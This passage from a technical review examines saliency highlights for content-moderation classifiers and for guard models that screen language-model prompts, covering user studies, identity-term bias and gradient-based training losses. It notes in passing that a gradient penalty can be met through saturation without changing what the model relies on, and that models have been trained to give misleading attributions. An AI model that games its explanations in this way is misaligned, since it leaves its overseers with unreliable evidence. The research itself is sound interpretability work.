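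The study compared how accurately participants labelled texts, which isn't the same as how well they understood the classifier, because a participant could get every label right while ignoring the highlights. Zafar and colleagues chose this measure partly because their classifiers labelled 92% of the reviews and 94% of the articles correctly, so predicting the classifier's answer would be nearly the same task as finding the correct one. They also wanted to know whether highlights help people who label texts with a model's assistance, and the measure suits that purpose.

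A classifier might flag the comment "My brother is a killer drummer. He murdered that solo." A moderator can correctly label it harmless without knowing whether the classifier reacted to "killer" or "murdered". To test whether the moderator understands the classifier, a researcher could ask whether it would still flag the comment if the second sentence were "He nailed that solo", then run it on the edited comment to check the answer. If moderators answer such questions better with sentence highlights than with word highlights, the sentence highlights have helped them understand the classifier.

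The evidence on people's preferences is also inconclusive. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), participants judged highlights on news articles that a model had summarised. They showed no significant preference between sentence highlights and highlights at several levels of detail. *CafGa* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely involved people directly in creating explanations at these levels.

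### Scattered words in moderated comments

*Improving Moderation of Online Discussions via Interpretable Neural Models* (Švec, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2018) compared gradient saliency with another highlighter on comments from a major Slovak news discussion platform. The dataset contained more than 20 million comments, including some that moderators had removed for insults, racism, profanity or spam.

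Their own highlighter was a trained selector. One network chooses words from a comment, and a second network tries to classify the comment using only those words. If the second network succeeds, the choice counts as a good one, so nobody has to mark words for training. The training loss also contains two penalties:

$$\lambda_1\|z\| + \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t - z_{t+1}|$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the selector chooses word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first penalty keeps the selection short. The second counts every switch between chosen and unchosen words. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a comment produce two switches, while three separate words produce six.

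Švec and colleagues marked the inappropriate words in 100 comments by hand to compare word selectors with saliency. The best selectors chose 10 to 15% of the words, and nearly 90% of those were marked words. Saliency did worse, and its highlights were more scattered, with unbroken runs averaging 1.5 words compared with 2.5 for the selector.

This evidence comes from real moderation data, but it measures plausibility, because the highlights were compared with what people had marked. The second penalty also trained the selector to choose neighbouring words, so longer runs were to be expected. The selector works with its own classifier, separate from the network that flags the comments, so its highlights could differ from what the flagging network relied on. The experiment used older recurrent networks and did not test sentence highlights. A study of whether the highlights made moderators faster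 was still under way when the paper appeared.

When highlighted words are scattered, colouring the whole sentence fills the gaps, which is a reasonable argument for highlighting sentences. Readers may also fill the gaps mentally. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that the importance scores of neighbouring words can bias how important people think a highlighted word is, probably depending on reading direction and whether the words form a phrase. But colouring the words in between is not evidence that the classifier used them. A tool could reduce this problem by colouring the sentence lightly and its highest-scoring words more strongly.

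### Highlights for people who judge toxicity

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested highlights on 480 crowd workers. Each worker read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and estimated what share of an earlier group had found each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments that their classifier got wrong, so that workers could only improve on it by recognising its mistakes.

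Workers with no assistance chose the right range 54.4% of the time, compared with 51.4% for those who saw only highlights, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When workers saw the classifier's prediction, adding highlights barely changed their accuracy or their agreement with the classifier, but it cut the average time per comment from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds.

Highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. Compared with no assistance, highlights alone raised the share of answers that underestimated a comment's toxicity from 27.6% to 35.3%, and lowered the share that overestimated it from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues think that people concentrated on the coloured text and overlooked toxicity elsewhere. This is a risk for sentence highlighters that mark only the highest-scoring sentence, especially if internal saturation has moved the highlight to an irrelevant one.

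The experiment also compared highlighting every passage classified as toxic, only the most toxic passage, or individual keywords. Accuracy was 52.4%, 52.6% and 51.8% respectively, with no significant differences. This suggests that switching from words to passages may not help much by itself, although about half the comments had little or no highlighting in any version because the classifier predicted they were harmless. The passage highlights came from a trained selector and the keywords from a simple word-based classifier, so the study didn't test gradient-based highlighting.

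### Moderators do better when highlights have labels

The study of Snapchat moderators by Calabrese and colleagues, described earlier, had a better result. Its highlights were labelled with their meaning, such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison". Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, thirteen didn't change and three became slower. All three slower moderators saw the highlights in their first round, when they were still getting used to the posts. A tenth of the posts had deliberately wrong explanations, but these didn't significantly reduce accuracy. Experienced moderators may be harder to mislead than crowd workers, but one experiment on hate speech can't establish that.

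A larger study, *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025), also used highlights based on meaning. It recruited 100 people through the crowd-work site Clickworker to moderate possible hate speech, with around 63 examples each. Some saw highlights of intent, such as a threat or a derogatory remark, and others saw highlights of the groups mentioned. The study also included random highlights to check whether useful content mattered or any highlighting would work as well.

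| Display | Accuracy | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.67 | 27 s |
| Intent | 0.79 | 33 s |
| Random, compared with intent | 0.66 | 38 s |
| Groups | 0.68 | 34 s |
| Random, compared with groups | 0.64 | 40 s |

Intent highlights raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over plain text, while random highlights didn't help. Unlike the Snapchat moderators, participants took longer with highlights than without them. The highlights came from a model trained on passages that GPT-4o had marked, not from the gradients of a classifier. Highlighting a threat also comes close to telling participants that the text is hateful, so the gain doesn't show that they understood the classifier better. The texts were also fairly clear cases, because Carvallo and colleagues included a text only if at least four out of five senior moderators agreed.

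Participants rated the intent highlights 3.81 out of 5 for usefulness and their random counterparts 2.69, so they could often tell when highlights were useless. An unfaithful highlight on a slur may be harder to detect, because it looks much more convincing than a random one. In *HateBuffer*, participants who could see a comment's original wording often relied on explicit expressions to decide whether it was hate speech, and highlighting a slur would encourage this habit.

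In these studies, labelled highlights helped people more than unlabelled ones did. Carton and colleagues suggest that plain highlighting fails because it doesn't show how the marked words relate to the judgement. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tried written explanations of the social biases that a statement implies and reported substantial benefits. A gradient map doesn't show why a sentence might break a policy. Even with the classifier's label next to the highlight, a moderator would have to work out which part of the sentence is the threat and whom it targets.

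Studies of this kind remain scarce. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 14 sources on moderation with large language models and found only one with primary evidence from people.

Research on other tasks gives another reason to measure more than average accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations and more detailed advice made people follow an AI system more often, without making them better at telling its good advice from its bad. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too heavily on a model when they saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning. When they saw only the evidence, they did no worse than unassisted people on the cases the model got wrong. A moderation tool can't easily hide the verdict, because a moderator who sees a highlighted sentence in a review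 queue already knows the classifier flagged the comment.

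## Can highlights show that a moderation classifier relies on the wrong thing?

Many toxicity classifiers react to the mere mention of a group. OpenAI's moderation models reacted this way to "all immigrants.", and *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives further examples. One classifier flagged "I like this city! There are many black people!" with a toxicity probability of 0.53 and "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged." with a probability of 0.88.

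The fault often comes from the training data. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 paper by Dixon and colleagues, which showed that training data often have an uneven distribution of identity terms, which are words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a group. If most training comments that contain the word "gay" are abusive, a classifier can reduce its training loss by treating the word itself as evidence of abuse.

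A sentence highlight can expose a classifier's mistaken reliance on an identity term when the term appears in an otherwise harmless sentence. A developer who sees "There are many black people!" highlighted as the toxic part of a comment will know that something is wrong. The mistake is much harder to see when the identity term is in the same sentence as an insult.

### One highlight, two classifiers

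Two hypothetical classifiers score the comment "The lift is broken again. Those Muslim drivers are idiots. Nobody answers the phone." Each adds up a contribution from every word and subtracts 1.2 to get a toxicity logit.

| Part of the comment | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "Muslim" | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| "idiots" | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Rest of that sentence | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The other two sentences together | 0.2 | 0.2 |

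Both classifiers reach a logit of 2.5, and in both the second sentence contributes 3.5 points. A sentence highlighter would correctly mark that sentence for both, even though classifier A relies on the name of the group and classifier B relies on the insult.

The token scores in the table separate the two classifiers at once. So do small edits to the comment:

| Edit | Probability from A | Probability from B |
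|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Delete the second sentence | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Change "Muslim" to "Christian" | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Change "idiots" to "late" | 0.91 | 0.38 |

"Christian" contributes 0.4 in classifier A, but in classifier B it contributes 0.2, the same as "Muslim". Deleting the sentence removes both the group's name and the insult, so it gives the same result for both classifiers. Swapping the identity term changes only classifier A's result.

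A good hate-speech classifier has to use the word "women" in "I hate women", so a high saliency score for an identity term isn't always a fault. The classifier is wrong when the term raises the hate-speech score of a harmless comment, or when the same insult gets a higher hate-speech score for one group than for another.

Swapping one group for another can miss the first of these errors. Suppose a classifier gives "Many Muslim families live here" a probability of 0.6. The probability stays at 0.6 when "Christian" or "Jewish" replaces "Muslim", but falls to 0.1 when the sentence names no religion. The classifier is reacting to any mention of religion. To detect this, a developer would also need to delete the term.

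### Testing sixteen kinds of score

Wang and colleagues tested whether the score on an identity term predicts the effect of swapping that term. They used two collections of comments labeled for toxicity, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and selected comments that mention race (black or white), gender, or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments that refer to a group with a slur, because slurs can be good evidence of toxicity.

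They fine-tuned two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers. They also asked three text-generating decoder models, Llama 3.2 3B and two sizes of Qwen3, whether each comment was toxic.

For each comment, they measured what they call individual unfairness. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label, $G'$ is the set of other groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten to mention group $g'$, then

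$$\text{IU}(x) = \Big|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{g' \in G'} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \Big|$$

For example, a comment that mentions Muslims might score 0.80, but 0.60 when the group is swapped for Christians and 0.70 when it is swapped for Jews. The two swaps average 0.65, so the unfairness is 0.15. Averaging can hide a difference, since swaps that score 0.70 and 0.90 would give an unfairness of 0. This can happen only for religion, where a comment has more than one alternative group.

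They then scored the identity terms in each comment with 16 variants of common explanation methods. If a comment contained several, they used the score with the largest absolute value. They calculated the correlation between these scores and individual unfairness separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute correlations. A high correlation means the scores can help identify the comments where the group's name makes the most difference.

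These are results for race in Civil Comments:

| Score for the identity term | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Mean of the gradient's components | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input, unsigned | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input, signed | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Occlusion, unsigned | 0.66 | 0.26 |
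| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The unsigned gradient scores did well in both models, and the signed ones did worse. Wang and colleagues found the same general pattern with the other models, on Jigsaw, and in a smaller test of tweet sentiment. For gender, the scores worked nearly as well when the researchers used only "he", "she" and three related pronouns, even though the fairness measure covered 222 words for each gender. This is encouraging because developers can't list every word that reveals a person's group.

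Wang and colleagues think signed scores do worse because they have to give the correct direction of each word's effect. Individual unfairness has no sign, so the test could also put signed scores at a disadvantage if the same term raises the probability in some comments and lowers it in others. But removing the sign from occlusion barely changed its correlations, which suggests that this disadvantage is small. Among the gradient scores, the mean of the gradient's components did worst in BERT, as it had in the planted-word tests, because positive and negative components cancel.

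The gradient norm may track individual unfairness partly because both are small when the classifier is certain. Individual unfairness is a change in probability, and a probability near 0 or 1 changes little whichever word someone swaps. If the researchers also took the gradient of the probability, as their notation suggests, that saturation also shrinks the gradient norm for the same comments. The two measures would then correlate even if the norm reflected only the classifier's certainty.

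Another of their results fits either explanation. When they ranked 4,000 Qwen3-4B predictions by the gradient norm of the identity term, swapping groups changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. Repeating the test with the gradient norm of an ordinary word, such as "drivers", would show how much of this difference comes from certainty alone.

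Even so, the gradient norm was more informative than prompting a language model. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of the 4,000 answers as influenced by stereotypes, and swapping groups changed those answers less than the others. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399 answers, and swapping groups changed those by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest.

A correlation of 0.50 is still a weak basis for judging one comment, because it accounts for only a quarter of the variation in unfairness. The gradient norm is better suited to choosing which comments to test with a swap. The gradient scores that worked best here are also unsigned, so a sentence highlighter can't use them to measure a sentence's contribution. A tool could rank sentences by signed scores and separately show the gradient norm of any identity terms as a warning.

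### Success did not follow faithfulness

Wang and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words and found no clear relationship between how well a method does on deletion tests and how well it finds biased predictions. In BERT, DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through the network's layers, had the best comprehensiveness, at 16.08, and a correlation with unfairness of 0.40. The gradient norm had a comprehensiveness of only 4.82 but a higher correlation, 0.50. Signed integrated gradients also had higher comprehensiveness than the unsigned version, 10.68 to 4.81, but were worse at finding unfairness.

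Comprehensiveness depends on the ranking of every word in a comment, while the bias test uses only the identity terms. Masking "Muslim" can also change a classifier's score when replacing it with "Christian" does not, because the classifier may respond to both words in the same way. A method can therefore be good at finding the words that support a decision but poor at showing whether the decision depends on which group is named.

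Scores that did well in automatic tests didn't always help people. In a small study, annotators looked at highlights for 48 comments and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with the measured unfairness at 0.43 for unsigned occlusion, 0.40 for attention and 0.12 for unsigned gradient × input, yet they found the gradient highlights the easiest to interpret. With so few comments, the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that highlights can be easy to interpret and still be a poor guide to bias.

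### Choosing the fairer classifier

A developer choosing between versions of a classifier might want to keep the one whose saliency maps give identity terms the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with seven versions of each encoder model and four prompts for each decoder model. Most of the versions used a known method for reducing bias. The researchers averaged each version's absolute scores for identity terms over 200 to 500 validation comments and checked whether this average predicted how unfair the version was on other comments.

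The scores did not rank the versions reliably. Some worked well for one kind of bias and one model, but none consistently matched the simple alternative of swapping the groups in the validation comments and measuring the change. That alternative ranked the versions perfectly for the decoder models, and it often takes less computation than producing explanations.

Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias change a model's attributions as well as its behaviour, which makes scores hard to compare between models. For example, if a developer halves every logit, the gradient norm of the logit also halves, so the classifier would seem to rely half as much on identity terms. Yet it would flag exactly the same comments at a 0.5 threshold.

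### From single comments to whole datasets

Before Wang and colleagues measured these relationships, other researchers had tried to find faults by combining saliency maps from thousands of texts. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, note that reading maps one at a time is tedious and can mislead a developer if the examples are unusual. They turned each map into a list with one place for every token in the vocabulary, kept the gradient norms of the five highest-scoring tokens and set the rest to zero. They then grouped texts with similar lists into clusters.

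In one cluster of film reviews that BERT labelled negative, the top tokens were mostly numbers. The reviewers had written ratings such as "3 out of 10", so the classifier could get the answer without using the rest of the review. A cluster of Wikipedia comments consisted of automatic messages beginning "redirect talk:", which the classifier apparently treated as a sign that a comment was harmless. Neither pattern would be obvious from a few highlighted texts.

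The same Wikipedia classifier gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a toxicity probability of 0.85. This looks like a general fault with identity terms, so Ebert and colleagues measured how strongly three lists of terms affected its predictions. They inserted each term at a random place in 10,000 harmless comments and also masked it wherever it occurred in toxic ones.

| Terms | Average rise when inserted | Average fall when masked |
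|---|---|---|
| 13 identity terms from earlier research | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10 terms most closely associated with the toxic label | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 10 terms with the highest average saliency | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Aggregated gradient norms were therefore good at finding terms that change the score. Despite the striking example, the identity terms had little effect on average, a rise of 0.06. But the effect varied between terms, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a few terms could still cause many false positives. A developer needs the result for each term as well as the average.

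Greco and colleagues used the combined scores to change the training data. They applied integrated gradients to a BERT toxicity classifier from the Detoxify software library, averaged each word's scores over the comments it had labelled toxic, and took the 400 highest-ranked words. GPT-3.5 classified 93 of these words as referring to characteristics that British equality law protects, such as race, religion and disability. Two experts selected 72 and 66, while a list from earlier research contained only 9.

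They retrained the classifier after deleting either the texts that contained the 93 words or just the words themselves. The number of protected words in the top 400 fell to 37 and 40, and F1 on the toxicity label stayed the same or improved slightly. However, 21 of the 37 words hadn't been in the first classifier's top 400, so removing one set of words had moved others up the list.

This is weaker evidence of a change in behaviour than it may seem, because Greco and colleagues used integrated gradients both to choose the words and to count them afterwards. A top 400 also always contains 400 words, however little each one affects the score. Inserting the protected words into harmless comments, as Ebert and colleagues did, would show whether the retrained classifier still reacts to them. The later finding that attributions don't reliably show which model is fairer is another reason to run that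 check.

Removing every protected word also has a drawback when the policy covers hate speech, because a classifier that never learned from the word "women" may miss comments such as "I hate women". These misses would barely lower the overall F1 if such comments are only a small part of the test set.

### Penalising the gradient of an identity term

Because a gradient is itself a differentiable quantity, developers can include it in the training loss. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for high scores on identity terms:

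$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{debias}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average score of the identity terms, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Training can lower this penalty without reducing the classifier's reliance on the term. Suppose an identity term has the value $x = 1$ and adds $3x$ to the logit. Training is meant to remove this contribution, but it might instead replace $3x$ with $3\cdot\min(1, 2x)$. The slope at $x = 1$ is then 0, so the penalty disappears, yet changing $x$ to 0 still lowers the logit by 3. This is another case of internal saturation, but here the training loss encourages it. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to produce misleading attributions.

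In Wang and colleagues' experiments, penalising gradient × input made BERT's predictions less sensitive to race. Swapping the racial groups had changed the probability by about 3.6 percentage points on average, and the penalty reduced this to 2.8 or 1.5 points, depending on how the researchers combined the numbers in each embedding. After this kind of training, the gradient norm remained useful for finding biased predictions, but attention became much less useful.

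Training on extra copies of the comments with the groups swapped, a method that uses no gradients, did better on this measure, reducing the average change to about 0.5 points. But in the main comparison, it widened the gap between the two racial groups in the share of toxic comments missed from 10 to 18 points. A classifier can treat two versions of the same comment alike and still have unequal error rates on the different comments that people actually write about each group.

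### Training gradients to fall on toxic phrases

*ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient in the opposite way, increasing it on the words that ought to matter. It deals with Chinese text, which most BERT-style models read one character at a time, and their saliency maps often highlight scattered characters that mean little on their own.

They first train a classifier on toxic and harmless labels and extract stretches of text with high saliency. Gemini 2.5 Pro then corrects these stretches to produce complete toxic phrases, so nobody has to mark the training texts by hand. In the next stage of training, the loss compares every token in a toxic phrase with every other token in the text. If $P$ is the set of toxic tokens, $N$ the set of other tokens, and $g$ a token's gradient norm, the comparison is

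$$L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\max(0,\; g_j - g_i + 1)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the toxic token's norm is at least 1 higher. For example, norms of 2.5 and 0.4 cost nothing, while norms of 1.0 and 0.4 cost 0.4. A second term sets limits within each text:

$$L_{\text{range}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\max(0,\; t - g_i) + \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\max(0,\; g_j - \tau)\right)$$

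The target $t$ is a fixed share of the text's highest norm, up to a cap, and $\tau$ is the 15th percentile of the text's norms. The full loss is the ordinary classification loss plus both terms and a third term that uses written arguments for and against calling each text toxic.

Li and colleagues use the gradient of the log-probability, and this gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.9, the norms of two logit gradients must differ by 10 for the norms of the log-probability gradients to differ by 1. At 0.999, they must differ by 1,000. Training might therefore reduce the loss partly by making the classifier less certain, which would change the saliency map for a reason unrelated to the toxic phrase.

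The highlights were tested on 2,533 texts in which people had marked the toxic phrases. The first score below counts a predicted phrase as correct if it overlaps enough with a marked one, and the second compares the predicted and marked text character by character.

| Method | Phrase F1 | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, top 15% of tokens | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| RoBERTa, continuous stretches | 65.1 | 55.2 |
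| RoBERTa with ToxiTrace, continuous stretches | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 79.7 |

Removing only the gradient loss lowered the phrase score to 65.2, almost exactly the score without ToxiTrace, so the improvement depended on that loss. ToxiTrace made the highlights much more plausible, but accuracy on a separate set of Chinese comments rose only from 82.7% to 83.8%.

### Do better highlights mean changed reliance?

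Li and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking the phrases that each model highlighted and measuring how much its toxicity probability fell. The fall was consistently larger for the model trained with ToxiTrace. For that model, masking the same number of random tokens slightly raised the average probability, from 0.887 to 0.902, so the highlighted phrases mattered more than random text.

But the test masked each model's own highlighted phrases. The ordinary RoBERTa may have relied on the same insults all along, but if its highlights were less accurate, masking them would miss those insults. ToxiTrace might also highlight longer phrases, and masking more text tends to cause a larger fall. The test shows that the new highlights are better at finding text the new model uses, but not that training changed what the model uses.

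A fairer comparison would mask the same human-marked phrases for both models. If the logit fell by 3 points in each, training would have improved the map but left the reliance on those phrases about the same. If it fell by 1 point before training and 3 points afterwards, the model would now rely on them more. Masking the harmless parts of the text for both models would show whether reliance on those parts had fallen.

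Research on attention shows that a map can change greatly without a similar change in the classifier. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) introduced SRA, the method mentioned earlier that trains attention to match words people have marked. SRA adjusts one of BERT's 144 attention heads and displays that head as the explanation. As the researchers increased the strength of this training from 0 to 100, a measure of agreement with the human marks rose from 0.02 to 0.57. The classifier's F1 stayed fairly stable, and its score for separating toxic from normal posts that mention identity groups stayed between 0.71 and 0.72.

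Compared with an ordinary BERT classifier's highlights, SRA's matched people's about four times as well, but removing the highlighted words lowered the prediction slightly less (0.417, against 0.447). The highlighted words did come closer to being sufficient for the prediction on their own, and the classifier got better at recognising toxic posts about identity groups. So the training changed the classifier's behaviour somewhat, but much less than the new highlights would suggest. Training gradients may work differently, because a gradient depends on the whole network and not on a single attention head.

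Pushing gradients towards toxic phrases could also strengthen the fault with identity terms. In explaining how they score a highlight, Li and colleagues use "people from Henan", a Chinese province, as an example of a correctly marked toxic phrase. A loss that raises the gradient on that phrase trains the classifier to be more sensitive to the name of a group. The highlight would match the human marks perfectly, but the classifier might become more likely to flag an innocent comment about Henan. Changing the province in harmless comments and comparing the classifier's scores before and after training would show whether that happens.

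## Does the method carry over to classifiers that guard language models?

A guard model screens the prompts sent to a language model, or the model's answers, and many guards are language models themselves. Anyone with a guard's weights can compute gradients through it, as with a comment classifier. But a guard's input may contain instructions, a written policy and a multi-turn conversation, its verdict is often a word, and some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict. Each of these differences affects what a highlighted sentence means.

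### A target for a verdict in words

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, print the instruction that their guard, LR-GUARD, receives with every prompt. It defines the two labels and tells the guard to write "Winner: safe" or "Winner: unsafe", followed by a short structured summary that repeats the label and lists any unsafe phrases. At each step, a language model gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary, but for the verdict only two matter:

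$$T = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$$

This is a contrastive target with the two verdict words as labels, like "yes" minus "no" in the *Pando* experiments. The sigmoid turns it into the probability of "unsafe" when only the two verdicts count:

$$\sigma(T) = \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{p_{\text{unsafe}}+p_{\text{safe}}}$$

Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60, "safe" has 0.39 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.01. Then $T$ is 0.43 and $\sigma(T)$ is 0.61. A guard that outputs the more likely of the two words flags the prompt whenever $T$ is above 0, but an operator who reads the logits can set a different threshold.

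As with other softmax classifiers, a single logit would be a poor target for a saliency map. The instruction to write one of two words raises the logits of both words far above those of the rest of the vocabulary, so a map of either logit could highlight that instruction.

The gradient also has to start from the right token. If the tokenizer splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", the target should compare "un" with "safe" at the first position, because the next token only completes the word. For longer verdicts, such as a category name, a developer can use the target in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), which adds up the log-probabilities of all the output's tokens. To compare two verdicts, the developer can subtract one verdict's sum from the other's.

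LR-GUARD outputs its verdict twice, and the first occurrence is the better one for computing the gradient. When the guard generates the second label, in its summary, "Winner: unsafe" is already part of its input. The gradient for the second label would probably fall mostly on that phrase and reveal little about the user's prompt.

### Keeping the policy out of the ranking

LR-GUARD's instruction defines an unsafe prompt as one that requests or encourages "harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous actions". These words are input tokens, so they have gradients too. A tool that ranks every sentence in the input by saliency might highlight this definition instead of anything the user wrote.

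The table shows invented scores for a policy sentence and a two-sentence prompt. The colours show each score divided by the highest score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Sentence | Score | Colour when ranked together | Colour for the user's text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: Requests for harmful acts are unsafe. | 6.0 | 1.00 | not shown |
| User: My neighbour plays the drums all night. | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
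| User: Write a letter that scares him into moving. | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The policy may well have a large effect on the verdict. But it is the same for every prompt, so it can't explain why the guard flagged one prompt and allowed another. A user who wants to rephrase the request also can't edit the policy. A developer testing a new rule might still want to rank the policy's sentences, but in a separate list.

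With integrated gradients, the baseline should keep the instructions and policy and replace only the user's tokens. The scores of the user's sentences then add up to the change in $T$ that the user's text causes under that policy. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) uses such a baseline, with zeros in place of the user's embeddings. Wang and colleagues prompted decoder models with a definition of hate speech, a comment and a question. They had less need to separate the comment from the rest of the prompt because they used only the scores of identity terms in the comment.

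Separating the policy doesn't remove every instruction, because users write instructions too. *First Token Matters* (2026) compared attributions for harmful words with those for "structural" tokens, which include line breaks and verbs such as "Write". The highest structural score was about twice the highest harmful-word score in ordinary chat models, and more than three times as high in models that reason before answering. These models were answering requests, not classifying them, but a guard's gradients might behave similarly. In the drums example, much of the second sentence's score could then come from "Write" instead of "scares". *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* leaves punctuation and formatting markers out of its scores to reduce noise. If the same is done with integrated gradients, the remaining scores no longer add up to the full change in the target.

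*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) divides the user's text by role, adding up gradient-based scores separately for sentences that give background and sentences that ask the question. Of several versions of a language model, only the one trained on reasoning about consequences gave the question a significantly higher positive score. That may show a change in what the model relies on, but scores from different versions are hard to compare, as with the debiased toxicity classifiers.

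### Evidence from earlier messages

Suppose a user writes that he wants to hurt his neighbour, asks for a soup recipe, and then asks when the neighbour's train gets in. The guard flags the conversation after the last question. A highlighter that scores only the latest message would mark the question about the train, which is harmless without the first message.

Subramanian and colleagues built a collection of 4,167 conversations for studying this problem. Conversations in its main part average about 17 turns, half of them the user's. They also trained a classifier, MTAG-Probe, to detect unsafe conversations and locate the evidence. Deleting words only from the user's final request reversed 2.2% of the classifier's verdicts on unsafe conversations. Deleting the highest-scoring words from earlier messages, up to 15% of the user's words, reversed 35.7%.

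Testing a long conversation by deletion takes many runs, as it does with a long post, so a shortlist based on gradients would be useful. Subramanian and colleagues tested gradient × input and integrated gradients on some of these conversations, but they took the gradient of the average log-probability of a chat model's first unsafe reply. Their scores therefore explain why the chat model gave that reply, not why a guard flagged it. To establish the correct explanations to compare against, they had replaced messages and phrases with neutral text, regenerated the rest of the conversation and measured how much less unsafe it became.

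Gradient × input ranked a correct message first in 71.6% of conversations, and integrated gradients did so in 49.5%. Both methods were poor at finding the exact passage. Given one character from the evidence and one from elsewhere, gradient × input ranked the evidence character higher 51.7% of the time and integrated gradients 53.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that saturation, or effects spread over a whole phrase, may explain this. If they pooled characters from different conversations, differences in overall gradient size between conversations would also lower these figures.

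This experiment didn't test sentences, which fall between characters and messages in length. It gives some reason to use gradients to choose which messages to examine, but little reason to trust them to identify the important sentence in a long message before testing that sentence by deletion.

### When the guard reasons first

LR-GUARD learned from an older guard, ARBITER, which writes the strongest harmless interpretation of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, and compares them before giving its verdict. The guard predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe" from an input that includes all this text.

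Suppose such a guard receives the prompt about the drums and writes, "The user wants to frighten a specific person, which is a threat." After that sentence, "unsafe" is almost bound to follow. An invented version of the target is

$$T = -3 + 5r + 0.5u$$

where $r$ is 1 if the reasoning calls the prompt a threat and $u$ is 1 if the prompt asks for the frightening letter.

| | $T$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
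| Original prompt and reasoning | 2.5 | unsafe |
| Delete the request, keep the reasoning | 2.0 | unsafe |
| Delete the request, generate new reasoning | −3.0 | safe |

Gradient × input gives the reasoning 5 points and the request 0.5. But without the request, the guard would not have written that reasoning, and $T$ would be 5.5 points lower. The gradient misses most of this effect because it is computed with the reasoning text held fixed, so it can't measure how a different prompt would have changed what the guard wrote.

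When Wang and colleagues considered reasoning models for their study of hate-speech classifiers, they found that the predictions were attributable mainly to the intermediate reasoning steps instead of the comment. They therefore left out reasoning models and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, so their encouraging results for gradient norms don't apply to guards that reason step by step before answering.

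One possible remedy is to trace influence back through the reasoning. Suppose 90% of the influence on the verdict comes from a reasoning sentence, 8% directly from the request and 2% directly from the complaint about drums. If 80% of the influence on the reasoning sentence comes from the request and 20% from the complaint, the request's total share is 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.80. Walker and Ewetz use this kind of calculation. In one of their maths problems, tracing through the generated steps identified two prompt sentences that were critical to the solution and that scoring the answer directly had missed.

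Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) also analyse reasoning sentence by sentence in *Thought Anchors*, because each generated token depends on all the earlier ones, which makes the computation hard to separate. They found that a few sentences have an outsized influence on what follows, typically those where the model plans or backtracks. In a guard model's reasoning, a sentence like "Let me reconsider" could therefore score highly while giving a moderator no information about the prompt.

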